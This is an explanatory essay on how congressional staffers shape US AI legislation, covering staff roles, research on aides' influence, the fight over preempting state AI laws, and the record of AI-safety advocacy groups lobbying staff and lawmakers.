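# Congressional staffers as a channel for influencing AI policy

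## What staffers do and what the advice says

Congressional staffers work for members of the United States Congress, its committees and its party leaders. Some handle the press, run the office or help constituents who have trouble with a federal agency. Others work on legislation by researching proposals, drafting bills, preparing hearings and advising members how to vote. People who want to shape federal policy on artificial intelligence often hear that the way to influence Congress is through these legislative staffers, either by becoming one or by earning their trust.

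### Who works on legislation

Most staffers work in a personal office, the staff of a single representative or senator. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, repeats a common description of these offices as 535 small businesses, each with its own priorities and culture. A chief of staff runs the office, and a legislative director runs its policy work. Under the director, several legislative assistants each cover a handful of policy areas. Legislative correspondents answer constituents' letters about policy. Staff assistants and interns are the most junior, and their work has little to do with lawmaking. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, lists handling requests for flags and helping with constituents' cases among a staff assistant's common duties.

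Committee staff work for a congressional committee, where members amend bills and decide whether to advance them. A staff director leads them, and counsels and "professional staff members" do most of the policy work. On each committee, the majority staff answers to the chair and the minority staff answers to the ranking member, who leads the minority. Committee aides tend to be more experienced and have often worked their way up through personal offices, according to the careers office at Washington University in St. Louis. A change of party control disrupts their jobs too. The type of committee also matters, because appropriations committees decide how much money agencies get, while authorizing committees write the laws that govern what agencies do.

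Leadership staff work for party leaders such as the Speaker of the House and influence which bills reach a vote. Outsiders know less about them than about other congressional staff. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, a longer profile of the job, ranks legislative posts with the leadership among the best for having an impact, but says its authors do not know much about what leadership aides do or how influential they are.

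All three groups can also call on nonpartisan support agencies. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) names the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office among them.

### One bill from idea to vote

The derivatives rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, are a well-documented example of how members of Congress and their staffers divide the work. Much of the account comes from the journalist Robert Kaiser's book *Act of Congress*, which 80,000 Hours quotes at length.

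Julie Chon had spent six years in finance before she joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Christopher Dodd, was writing the Senate's bill. In October 2009 she flew to Turkey for a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and happened to sit next to an official of the Bank for International Settlements, the body through which rich countries coordinate bank regulation. They talked about derivatives for most of the nearly eight hours they sat together. She came home with academic research and a list of contacts, including names he had given her. Chon then looked for people who could persuade her colleagues. She brought in Steve Eisman, a hedge fund manager who had bet against the housing market, to meet the aides of committee members from both parties, and an executive from the investment firm BlackRock to brief senators and staff. Dodd's team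 wrote its first draft that month. The draft gave regulators the power to force most derivatives trades onto exchanges and to demand collateral for the rest.

Chon started on a committee whose chairman already wanted a bill, but ideas for bills more often start in a member's personal office. A legislative assistant hears an idea from a constituent, a lobbyist or another aide, takes it to the member, and works with the chamber's lawyers to turn it into legal text. The assistant then looks for other members to cosponsor the bill.

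Once a committee has the bill, its staff take over most of the detailed work. They help choose witnesses for hearings, write questions and statements for members, and negotiate amendments before the committee votes. A hearing can matter long before any bill exists. Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, heard about the first AIDS cases while visiting the Centers for Disease Control and organized the first congressional hearing on the disease in April 1982. The Ryan White Act, which funded care for people with HIV, followed in 1990.

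If the committee approves the bill, party leaders and their aides decide whether and when it comes to the floor. Legislative assistants in members' personal offices write recommendations on how to vote. The other chamber must also pass the bill, and staff do much of the bargaining over differences between the two versions. 80,000 Hours notes that most policy changes have to be attached to a must-pass bill, such as the defence bill that Congress expects to pass every year. An aide with a good idea therefore needs the consent of the people who control that bill.

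Chon's story is persuasive evidence of what an aide can do, but weaker evidence of what her work changed. It rests partly on her own recollection. A financial crisis had already put regulation at the top of the agenda, and her contacts in Turkey were telling her that international support for stricter rules was converging. Some version of the derivatives section might well have appeared without her.

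### Why members lean on aides

Members delegate because they have little time. House members face an election every two years, and 80,000 Hours points out that they may spend a huge share of their time on fundraising and campaigning. Edward Kennedy, who sat in the Senate for almost half a century, estimated in his memoir that staff do 95 percent of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills.

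Aides are also short of time. ASLO's *Careers in Public Policy*, written for members of a society of aquatic scientists, says a congressional staffer must be a generalist. A Senate aide might handle the environment, Native American affairs and education at once. House aides usually handle more subjects because their offices are smaller, while committee aides handle fewer than personal staff. An aide who "covers AI" in a House office probably covers several unrelated subjects in the same week, and aides commonly work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session.

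Junior staffers' pay is low for Washington. The most detailed pay figures in 80,000 Hours' staffing profile are from the Congressional Research Service for 2013, so they are useful for comparing ranks but not for estimating current pay.

| Position | House average, 2013 | Senate average, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent (personal office) | $38,589 | $39,396 |
| Legislative assistant (personal office) | $48,395 | $65,043 |
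| Legislative director (personal office) | $79,804 | $128,555 |
| Chief of staff (personal office) | $143,800 | $161,550 |
| Professional staff member (committee) | $92,189 | $102,714 |
| Counsel (committee) | $112,593 | $113,373 |
| Staff director (committee) | $167,470 | $162,070 |

A professional staff member on a House committee earned nearly twice as much as a legislative assistant in a House personal office. That gap gives able aides a reason to move to a committee or leave Congress.

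The staffing profile reports an impression, drawn from interviews and reading, that staffers often leave after a few years and seldom treat the job as a lifelong career. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years, so an aide who leaves after a few years may do so soon after gaining real influence. Turnover also forces outsiders to rebuild relationships each time an aide moves on. But it opens posts to newcomers quickly, which is part of the career's appeal to people who want to advance fast.

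### Becoming a staffer

80,000 Hours suggests that people who think the most important decisions on AI will come within three to five years consider congressional staff jobs, because these often require only a bachelor's degree and promotion can be fast. It also suggests fellowships that place people in government quickly, such as those run by Horizon and TechCongress.

The guide gives three rules of thumb for choosing where to work, other things being equal. Senate offices matter more than House offices, because there are 100 senators to 435 representatives and a single senator can stall a bill or extract concessions. Committees matter more than personal offices, because they do most of the substantive work on bills. The majority party matters more than the minority, because it holds the committee chairs and decides what comes up for a vote.

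80,000 Hours hedges these rules heavily, and in places the hedges matter more than the rules:

- An influential member can outweigh an entire committee, and a very effective representative can do more than some senators.
- Some offices let junior aides write legislation and lead meetings, while others run everything from the top. Only current or former staff can say which is which.
- Working for the minority limits what an aide can achieve now, but still builds skills and contacts.
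- Senators have larger staffs, so each aide has a smaller share of the senator's attention. (This one comes from the staffing profile, which still lists how much better the Senate is than the House among its open questions.)

Many offices fill their vacancies through personal networks and never advertise them, so a beginner usually takes whatever is open. The rules are therefore more useful for choosing a later job than a first one. The profile recommends joining the personal office of a committee chair as one route, since that improves the odds of a later move to the committee.

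The profile argues that the job is important partly because aides can influence large budgets. In conversations with government employees, its authors heard of several occasions when one aide on an appropriations committee raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. They conclude that an aide on a relevant committee may be able to do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes. By comparison, they put a foundation's programme officer at up to $10–20 million a year.

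I would not put much weight on the number. -->

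## How far staff shape legislation

Julie Chon's story is a single case, and political scientists have debated for decades how much power aides have in general. In 1981, Robert Salisbury and Kenneth Shepsle saw aides as so closely tied to the member they work for that they act as extensions of that member. Barbara Romzek and Jennifer Utter argued in 1997 that legislative aides act with some autonomy. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, call these the "pawns" and "puppetmasters" theories, and note that most of the earlier evidence was qualitative.

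The case for becoming a staffer to improve AI policy depends partly on how much autonomy aides have. If aides are extensions of the member, a newcomer will mostly carry out the member's existing plans, but if they have real autonomy, the newcomer may get to change those plans.

### What happens when an aide changes offices

Bills do not name the aides who wrote them, so researchers cannot directly count an aide's output. Kao and Ji, both at Harvard, instead used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover 732 representatives and about 15,000 of their personal office staff. About 2,800 of those staff moved between offices, which makes it possible to separate an aide's effect from the member's.

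Suppose Office A produces 20 bills a quarter and Office B produces 10. An aide moves from A to B, after which A drops to 18 and B rises to 12. This suggests that she adds about 2 bills a quarter wherever she works. If neither office's output had changed, it would suggest that she adds nothing and that the difference between the offices comes from the members or the aides who stayed.

Kao and Ji's model does this for all the moves at once. It treats an office's bills each quarter as the sum of its aides' individual effects, an effect for the office itself (including the member), an effect for the quarter, and noise. Suppose the model estimates that A's aides together add an average of 7 bills a quarter and B's aides add 3. Staff then account for 4 bills, or 40 percent, of the 10-bill gap between the two offices.

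Kao and Ji estimate that staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap between above-median and below-median offices in the number of bills they write. They used three methods to estimate this share, both for bills at several stages and for a score that also reflects each bill's importance. One method compares the office an aide left with the one she joined.

| Outcome | High- against low-output offices | Before and after an aide's first move | Bayesian model |
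|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% | about 40% | 37% |
| Bills leaving committee | 20–25% | 40–50% | mostly above 40% |
| Bills passing the House | 20–25% | 40–50% | mostly above 40% |
| Bills becoming law | about 40% | 40–50% | mostly above 40% |
| Score weighted by importance | about 40% | 50–60% | 29% |

By the first method, personal staff matter less once a bill reaches committee or the House floor. That is plausible, since committee aides and party leaders take over at those stages, but the other two methods don't show this decline. The figures for laws are also less reliable than those for bills, because so few bills become law. Kao and Ji estimated each aide's effect from half of the quarters and used it to predict output in the other half. This worked for bills introduced, but the estimates for laws were too imprecise to detect the effect of an aide's arrival.

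The 40 percent is the share of the gap that reflects differences between offices' aides, not the aides' share of influence over law. If every office had equally good aides, that figure would be zero, even if aides wrote every word of every bill. An aide who drafts quickly also raises the bill count whether she or her boss chose the subject. An aide who only follows orders could therefore score as highly as an independent one, so the bill counts do little to settle the old dispute.

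Kao and Ji count a bill as "written" by every office whose member was an original cosponsor, meaning one who signed on when the bill was introduced, because they take those offices to be its authors. The average office had about 16 such bills a quarter. Some offices probably did little more than add a name, so part of what the measure captures may be skill at joining other members' bills rather than drafting.

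The staff share also covers the effect of everything that follows an aide from job to job, including any lobbyists who hand her finished text. But the work of aides who never moved is counted in the office's share. When Kao and Ji added those aides to the Bayesian model, the staff share rose to about 65 percent. Moves are not random either, since a productive office may hire aides whose output is already rising. Kao and Ji found no trend in output before aides moved, which counts against that explanation. They also tried to isolate moves with outside causes, such as a member's election defeat. This gave a staff share of 85.5 percent, but the estimate is so uncertain that they use it only to check the direction of any bias.

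The median aide adds almost no bills, since only about a quarter of aides do legislative work, but a handful add as many as a typical member. Kao and Ji estimate that a person in a legislative job produces three to four times as many bills as the same person would in most other jobs. Promotion to chief of staff, the most senior job in a personal office, cuts output to about a third of the ordinary level.

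An aide's effect on how many bills her office writes appears in the quarter she arrives and is gone in the quarter she leaves, though any laws she helped pass remain in force.

Kao and Ji's work on ideology bears more directly on whether aides pursue their own ideas. They placed each office's bills on the left–right scale that political scientists derive from votes in Congress, then estimated how much members and aides each contribute to the differences between offices. Members account for about 70 percent of those differences and most of the division between the parties. Within each party, aides seem to moderate the more extreme members. By the main estimate, bills would be 22 percent more extreme without aides. That result is shaky, because the estimate fell to about 4 percent, with a range that included zero, when Kao and Ji used another method to place the bills on the scale.

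A second scale captures disagreements that do not follow the left–right divide, and aides account for about 78 percent of the differences on it. This is the study's best evidence for the "puppetmaster" view. The finding might extend to AI, which has often divided each party internally, but Kao and Ji did not examine AI bills separately, and scholars have trouble saying what the second scale measures. Their method also assumes that whoever produces more of an office's bills has more say over their content, which is close to the point in dispute.

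### Whose aides make a difference

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) examines whether House members get more done when their legislative aides have more experience. It measures this with the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which Kao and Ji also used. The score tracks the bills a member sponsors through five stages, from introduction to becoming law, and gives more credit to important bills than to commemorative ones. The average member scores 1 in each two-year Congress. The score leaves out amendments and behind-the-scenes work on other people's bills, so a member who adds an AI provision to the defence bill may get no credit.

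Crosson and colleagues found no clear gain for the average member. Members whose aides were more experienced did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11) and shrank towards zero when the researchers excluded committee chairs. Having more aides, or spending more on them, made no difference.

Chairs were another matter. For an ordinary member, each extra year of combined experience among the legislative aides went with a change of −0.0006 in the score, which is effectively nothing. For a chair, the model adds 0.134 to that figure, making 0.1334 points a year. Chairs' aides had 13.7 years of combined experience on average, with a standard deviation of 7.52 years. A rise of one standard deviation therefore goes with a gain of

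0.1334 × 7.52 ≈ 1.0 point.

That is as much as the average member achieves in an entire Congress.

New members also gained, but less. Five more years of combined staff experience went with a score about 11 percent higher for a first-term member, with a margin of error from just above zero to 21 percent. The benefit lasted into the second term and then faded. Members also did better the longer their most experienced legislative aide had served, whether or not they were chairs.

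Crosson and colleagues compared the same members over time, so the results do not simply reflect talented legislators attracting veteran aides. They could still reflect timing, because a chair who is about to push a major bill has good reason to hire veterans first. The study also covers only personal staff. A chair who recruits well for the personal office probably recruits well for the committee too, so committee aides may account for some of the one-point gain. Kao and Ji cite a 2023 finding by Emily Ommundsen that committees with experienced staff produce more legislation.

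Kao and Ji's estimates also suggest that aides and members need each other. Within an office, one strong aide can stand in for several average ones. But excellent aides cannot make up for an ineffective member, and an office with a better balance of the two produces more. This supports 80,000 Hours' suggestion to join the personal office of a committee chair. It also means that much depends on whom an aide works for, which most beginners do not get to choose.

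### Who decided the fight over state AI laws

The long fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption) has involved nearly everyone who can make or block federal policy. It began in earnest with a must-pass bill. Party leaders and committee chairs like to put contested provisions in such bills because members usually have to accept or reject the whole package.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their party's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the ban. Committee aides presumably drafted the provision, but the Republicans who ran the Energy and Commerce Committee wanted it and defended it in public.

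The Senate took up the bill in June. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states enforcing AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban.

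In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that Republicans were once more "shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked to add the provision to the annual defence bill, but the final bill passed without it.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed the executive order that The Markup covered in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of this was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can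 Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Colorado still replaced its AI law, one of the most ambitious in any state, with a weaker one. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

The next attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. A leading House Democrat had undercut the plan within a week, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

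Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety information, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Its preemption clause, which is narrower than the draft's, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in those three areas but would still let them apply general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. In early September, LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

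Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. In the House, the majority leader sets the floor schedule, and a committee dominated by the Speaker's allies sets the terms of debate on major bills. Members can force a vote only if 218 of them sign a petition. On 16 September, ten members from both parties wrote to House leaders urging them to take up AI legislation immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte signed the letter, although his own party controlled the House. Saxena reported the next day in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven had reached the floor. Leaders did have time for a related bill on data centres' energy costs, which the House passed on the day of the letter, according to the Associated Press.

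Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will set its schedule from January. On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican offered another plan, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, it expires and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Any bill would also have to pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or a veto override.

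At each of these points, someone above the staff made the decisive choice. Senators struck the first ban, House leaders left AI bills waiting, and the president issued the order. The governors, and the voters who changed control of the House, were outside Congress. An aide with a good compromise on preemption could not have put it to a vote.

Staff may still have had influence, since their advice to members is private. An aide could have helped persuade Blackburn to abandon her deal with Cruz, for example. Preemption is also an unusually hard test of staff influence. The president, the governors and the largest AI companies all had a stake in it, so members and leaders had good reason to make the decisions themselves. An aide probably has more influence over a technical provision that attracts little outside attention.

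If staff shaped Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, they most likely influenced its wording. The cover names only the two members, but two members of Congress do not write 269 pages by themselves. Between June and July, the preemption clause shrank from a broad ban to three specific areas. Trahan said that her side had worked with Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, to address its criticisms of the draft, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Aides normally handle that kind of negotiation. But Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and may well have supplied many of the ideas himself, and nobody outside the two offices can tell which changes an aide proposed.

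## Whether outsiders can persuade staff

Trahan already wanted an AI bill when her side worked with Public Knowledge on the Great American AI Act, so the group did not have to convince her that Congress should act. Much successful lobbying may involve lawmakers who already want to act, which makes it hard to tell how often outsiders change anyone's mind.

An outsider who gets a meeting has access, but persuasion means getting the office to back something it would otherwise have opposed or ignored. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help offices that already agree with them. In their model, a legislator has limited time and staff to divide among several goals. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence or draft text helps the office get further on one of those goals without changing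 what the legislator wants.

Suppose an aide has ten hours a month for technology policy and spends four of them on AI. An advocacy group gives her a memo and bill text that would have taken her six hours to write. Her office now gets ten hours of work on AI, though nobody there has changed their mind. The same package is no use to an office that opposes the bill. If Hall and Deardorff are right, outsiders should spend less time on sceptics and more on finding sympathetic offices and doing work for them.

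### What the experiments found

The best experiment in Congress itself looks more like a subsidy than an attempt at persuasion. In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups (*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). The control group received publicly available research on child and family policy. In the treatment group, trained staff asked aides what their office was working on and what evidence it needed, then matched the office with researchers who could write fact sheets, brief aides or review bill language. Legislative assistant was the most common job among the aides who answered the surveys.

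Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. The share of offices that introduced at least one bill with such language was 23.3 percent higher in the treatment group. Offices in the two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the help seems to have changed the content of the bills rather than whether offices introduced them.

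The change in what offices did was real but modest. A bill could count as using research if it only called for a study, and Crowley and colleagues did not test whether the bills were better or more likely to pass. Aides' attitudes barely changed. Those in the treatment group valued research 7 percent more as a way to understand issues (p = 0.04), but no more as a way to design policy or argue for a position. The programme also avoided lobbying, and helping children is an easier goal to agree on than restricting a powerful industry.

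*Social Lobbying* (Christian Grose and colleagues, 2022) tested lobbying aides directly to win support for an education item in a state budget. Lobbying aides raised their legislators' public support by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner. Lobbying in the capitol building had no such effect. A dinner lasts longer than an office meeting and may create a sense of obligation, so the result does not show that aides found the arguments more convincing at dinner. This approach would also be hard to copy in Washington, where ethics rules generally bar congressional staff from accepting dinner from a lobbyist.

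*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no effect from lobbyists. It reports four experiments in two state legislatures with three lobbyists who already had good relationships there. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about real proposals.

| Proposals | Legislators | How the lobbyist made the case | Measure of support | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
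| 16 bills on veterans | 81 | In person | Cosponsoring a bill | None detected |
| Two higher education budget items | 210 | Email | Posting on Twitter | None detected |
| The same two items a year later | 206 | Email and post | Posting on Twitter | None detected |
| Student aid | 196 | Email | Posting on Twitter | No legislator in either group posted |

Repeated briefings did not help either. Among legislators who served through both years of the higher education experiments, 2.4 percent of those the lobbyist never briefed supported the items, compared with 3.2 percent of those briefed once and 1.2 percent of those briefed twice.

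The veterans experiment had a further arm. A disabled veteran who lobbied as a volunteer briefed some legislators, and a nonpartisan staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave others the same information. The volunteer met 22 of his 24 legislators and had no detectable effect. The staffer met 25 of 29 and raised support by about 4 percentage points. (The raw gap was over 10 points, but by chance the staffer's legislators had received more briefings on two bills that were already popular.)

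This result is evidence for becoming a staffer, not for trying to persuade one, because the staffer delivered the message and legislators were the ones who changed their behaviour. But it comes from one staffer and one volunteer, who may have differed in skill as well as position. An experiment the year before found a similar gain, but it involved the same staffer, so it does not show that other aides could do as well. Most congressional aides also work for a member or a party, so they lack the nonpartisan standing that Camp and colleagues think made this staffer credible.

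The failed attempts at persuasion are also limited as evidence. Three of the four experiments relied on written messages, which busy offices can easily ignore, and a legislator might help a lobbyist without tweeting about it. More importantly, the lobbyists arrived after others had largely settled the text. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when offices are choosing subjects and drafting provisions. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts much the same, since there is little work for a lobbyist to take over once a bill is finished.

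### Whom aides hear from

Campaign donations help people get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were campaign donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents. Visitors described as donors met members or senior staff three to four times as often. The experiment measured only access, so it cannot show whether donors got anything else from the meetings.

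The people aides meet may also affect how they see the public. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior aides to estimate what their constituents thought about several policies. Most were badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information tended to be further off. This is a correlation, and aides may seek out groups that share their existing assumptions. But the aides' errors suggest that an advocate with good local polling could tell an office something it doesn't know.

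AI companies can afford to meet with staff far more often than their critics can. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that advocated binding safety rules. His organisation needed about $1.6 million a year, a fifteenth as much. Universities also compete for aides' attention. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI held a three-day *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in August.

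Chatbots may reduce the value of some of this help. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would offer Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to members and staff. An aide who can get a passable explanation of AI licensing from a chatbot has less need for an outsider's introductory briefing. But she still needs to know which groups will oppose a bill and which senator might sponsor it, and an experienced advocate is more likely than a chatbot to have reliable answers.

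### AI advocates' meetings with staff

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a December 2023 dialogue between Akash and hath on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed account of such lobbying. Akash had been working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on a response to a government consultation. Most AI governance specialists Akash asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. In May and June 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, Akash went to Washington, sent a mass email to technology aides and held 50 to 70 meetings.

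Aides turned out to be easy to reach. Many were desperate to learn about AI and grateful for someone who would answer basic questions. Few dismissed the risk of extinction as science fiction, and some were already worried about it, but they rarely made plans to act. Aides were often glad that someone else was working on the problem. In about a tenth of offices, aides said their member was interested enough to consider introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

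Akash was wary of reading much into friendly meetings, since aides are supposed to be kind to visitors. Some aides showed clearer interest by sharing drafts, asking further questions or making introductions, including two to members of Congress. By the end, Akash could name about four staffers, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. One was a Republican and three were Democrats. Akash thought most of the trip's value came from finding these allies, which fits Hall and Deardorff's theory better than the idea that outsiders persuade sceptical offices.

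A commenter on the dialogue objected that Akash had not mentioned committees, where bills get negotiated, or their chairs. The commenter argued that members with little power are the easiest to meet and that their aides are skilled at making visitors feel heard. Akash agreed that committees are extremely important and advised advocates to look for a sympathetic chair and at least one committee member willing to champion the bill, but did not say how many of the original meetings had been with aides to such members. This matters because Crosson and colleagues found that experienced aides help committee chairs much more than they help ordinary members.

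Akash passed some of these contacts to the Center for AI Policy, which launched in June 2023. Over the next two years, its small team held 406 congressional meetings. It tried to meet with most of the aides responsible for AI about once a quarter and hosted expert panels and happy hours to meet more of them. In February 2025, it brought student groups from 14 universities to demonstrate AI risks to staffers.

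Green-Lowe described the results in a May 2025 appeal for donations, which gave him a reason to present them well. He still did not treat the number of meetings as proof of influence, acknowledging that offices will often give an unwelcome group a meeting or two with a junior aide because refusing would cause more offence. He put more weight on repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee counsels, who had begun asking for his group's advice.

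Green-Lowe's strongest evidence was that three offices accepted the group's edits to their bills. The edits would, for example, have given a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He did not name the offices, saying that would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. Like Public Knowledge, the group had improved bills that their sponsors already wanted.

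The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. Green-Lowe said that several funders had turned it down without giving specific criticisms. Hiring mistakes, internal disagreements and funders' caution about political advocacy seem to have contributed. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether lobbying staffers works, but it does show that the approach is hard to fund. Relationships with aides take years to build, and a funder who wants results within a year may see only a list of meetings.

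### How to run a meeting

People who have done this work give similar advice, based on experience rather than experiments. Some of it comes from Britain, where Leticia García Martínez briefed lawmakers for the campaign group ControlAI. She describes her lessons in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

- **Bring one printed page.** Akash's consultation response ran to more than 20 pages, and Akash later wished it had been much shorter.
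- **Bring draft bill text.** Many aides asked Akash for it, and Akash thought that having some would have made them take the proposal more seriously.
- **Find out who supports and opposes the idea.** Green-Lowe said that aides often asked what a particular group thought of his proposals, because most offices only want to back a bill that could pass.
- **Explain it from the beginning, without jargon.** Lawmakers need to be able to repeat the argument in their own words. García Martínez also found it better to start with warnings from well-known scientists and company chiefs than to rely on her own authority.
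- **Ask for something specific, then follow up.** García Martínez wrote repeatedly to people who had not replied and says that nobody got angry. She also ended meetings by asking who else might be interested.

Some of the advice is out of date. In a later comment on the dialogue, probably from early 2025, Akash wrote that advocates no longer needed to convince people in Washington that AI matters for national security. Akash advised them instead to explain particular dangers, especially AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and to bring concrete proposals. Akash also advised them to show how a policy would serve American interests, since officials care less about what would be best for humanity as a whole.

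### Going straight to lawmakers

ControlAI tries to brief lawmakers themselves and asks each to take a public position. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments. About a third then backed a statement that acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A public signature is better evidence of persuasion than a friendly meeting, because the lawmaker may have to defend it.

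By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. About three full-time staff had done most of the work. Among lawmakers who had not already backed the campaign, roughly half of those it met then signed. The assessment ranks it among the fastest and cheapest of the British campaigns it considers, but the ranking depends on which signatories one counts. Only 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so the campaign signed up about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in 12 months, but it started with a much more familiar cause and well-connected leaders.

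The signatures have not yet led to a law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, but British governments usually control what Parliament passes. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

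Approaching members of Congress directly has also run into a practical limit, because even a group that would rather speak to members ends up speaking mostly to their staff. Over about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. In Canada, one person met about 100 lawmakers in a similar period. According to Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), that person had briefed more than 135 by November 2026, and over 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement. Staffing probably explains part of the difference. British MPs typically have three to five aides, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, while congressional offices have legislative aides who can take a meeting in the member's place.

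Events can win attention for a proposal when years of meetings have not. In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that talk of banning superintelligence produced "blank stares" from aides and a quick end to the meeting. By September 2026 there were bills to ban it in both countries, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). That week, warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed many in Congress, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators from both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other experts, bypassing the usual route through aides.

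Earlier meetings with staff may have made Congress more willing to listen, but nobody has shown that they did. Green-Lowe had expected a crisis of this kind to matter more than persuasion. He planned to have draft legislation and trusted contacts ready for when Congress wanted to act, but his organisation closed before the crisis came.

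## Placing technical experts in congressional offices

Outside advocates can run out of money before lawmakers want their help, as Green-Lowe's group did. Fellowships are meant to avoid this problem by paying technical experts to work in congressional offices for a year or two. The premise is that Congress is short of expertise and that an expert on the staff will improve its decisions.

### The shortage of expertise

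In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, asked senior staffers about their access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise. Kornberg and Kinsella report that 81 percent called this access "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with it.

Things may have improved since. The foundation ran another survey in late 2023, and *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that the share of "very satisfied" staffers had risen by 20 percentage points since 2022. But only 138 of more than 2,700 invited staffers took part. According to the Partnership for Public Service, which helped run the 2022 survey, the organisers had recruited that survey's 128 staffers as respected experts on the institution. Some of the rise could therefore be due to differences in who answered the two surveys.

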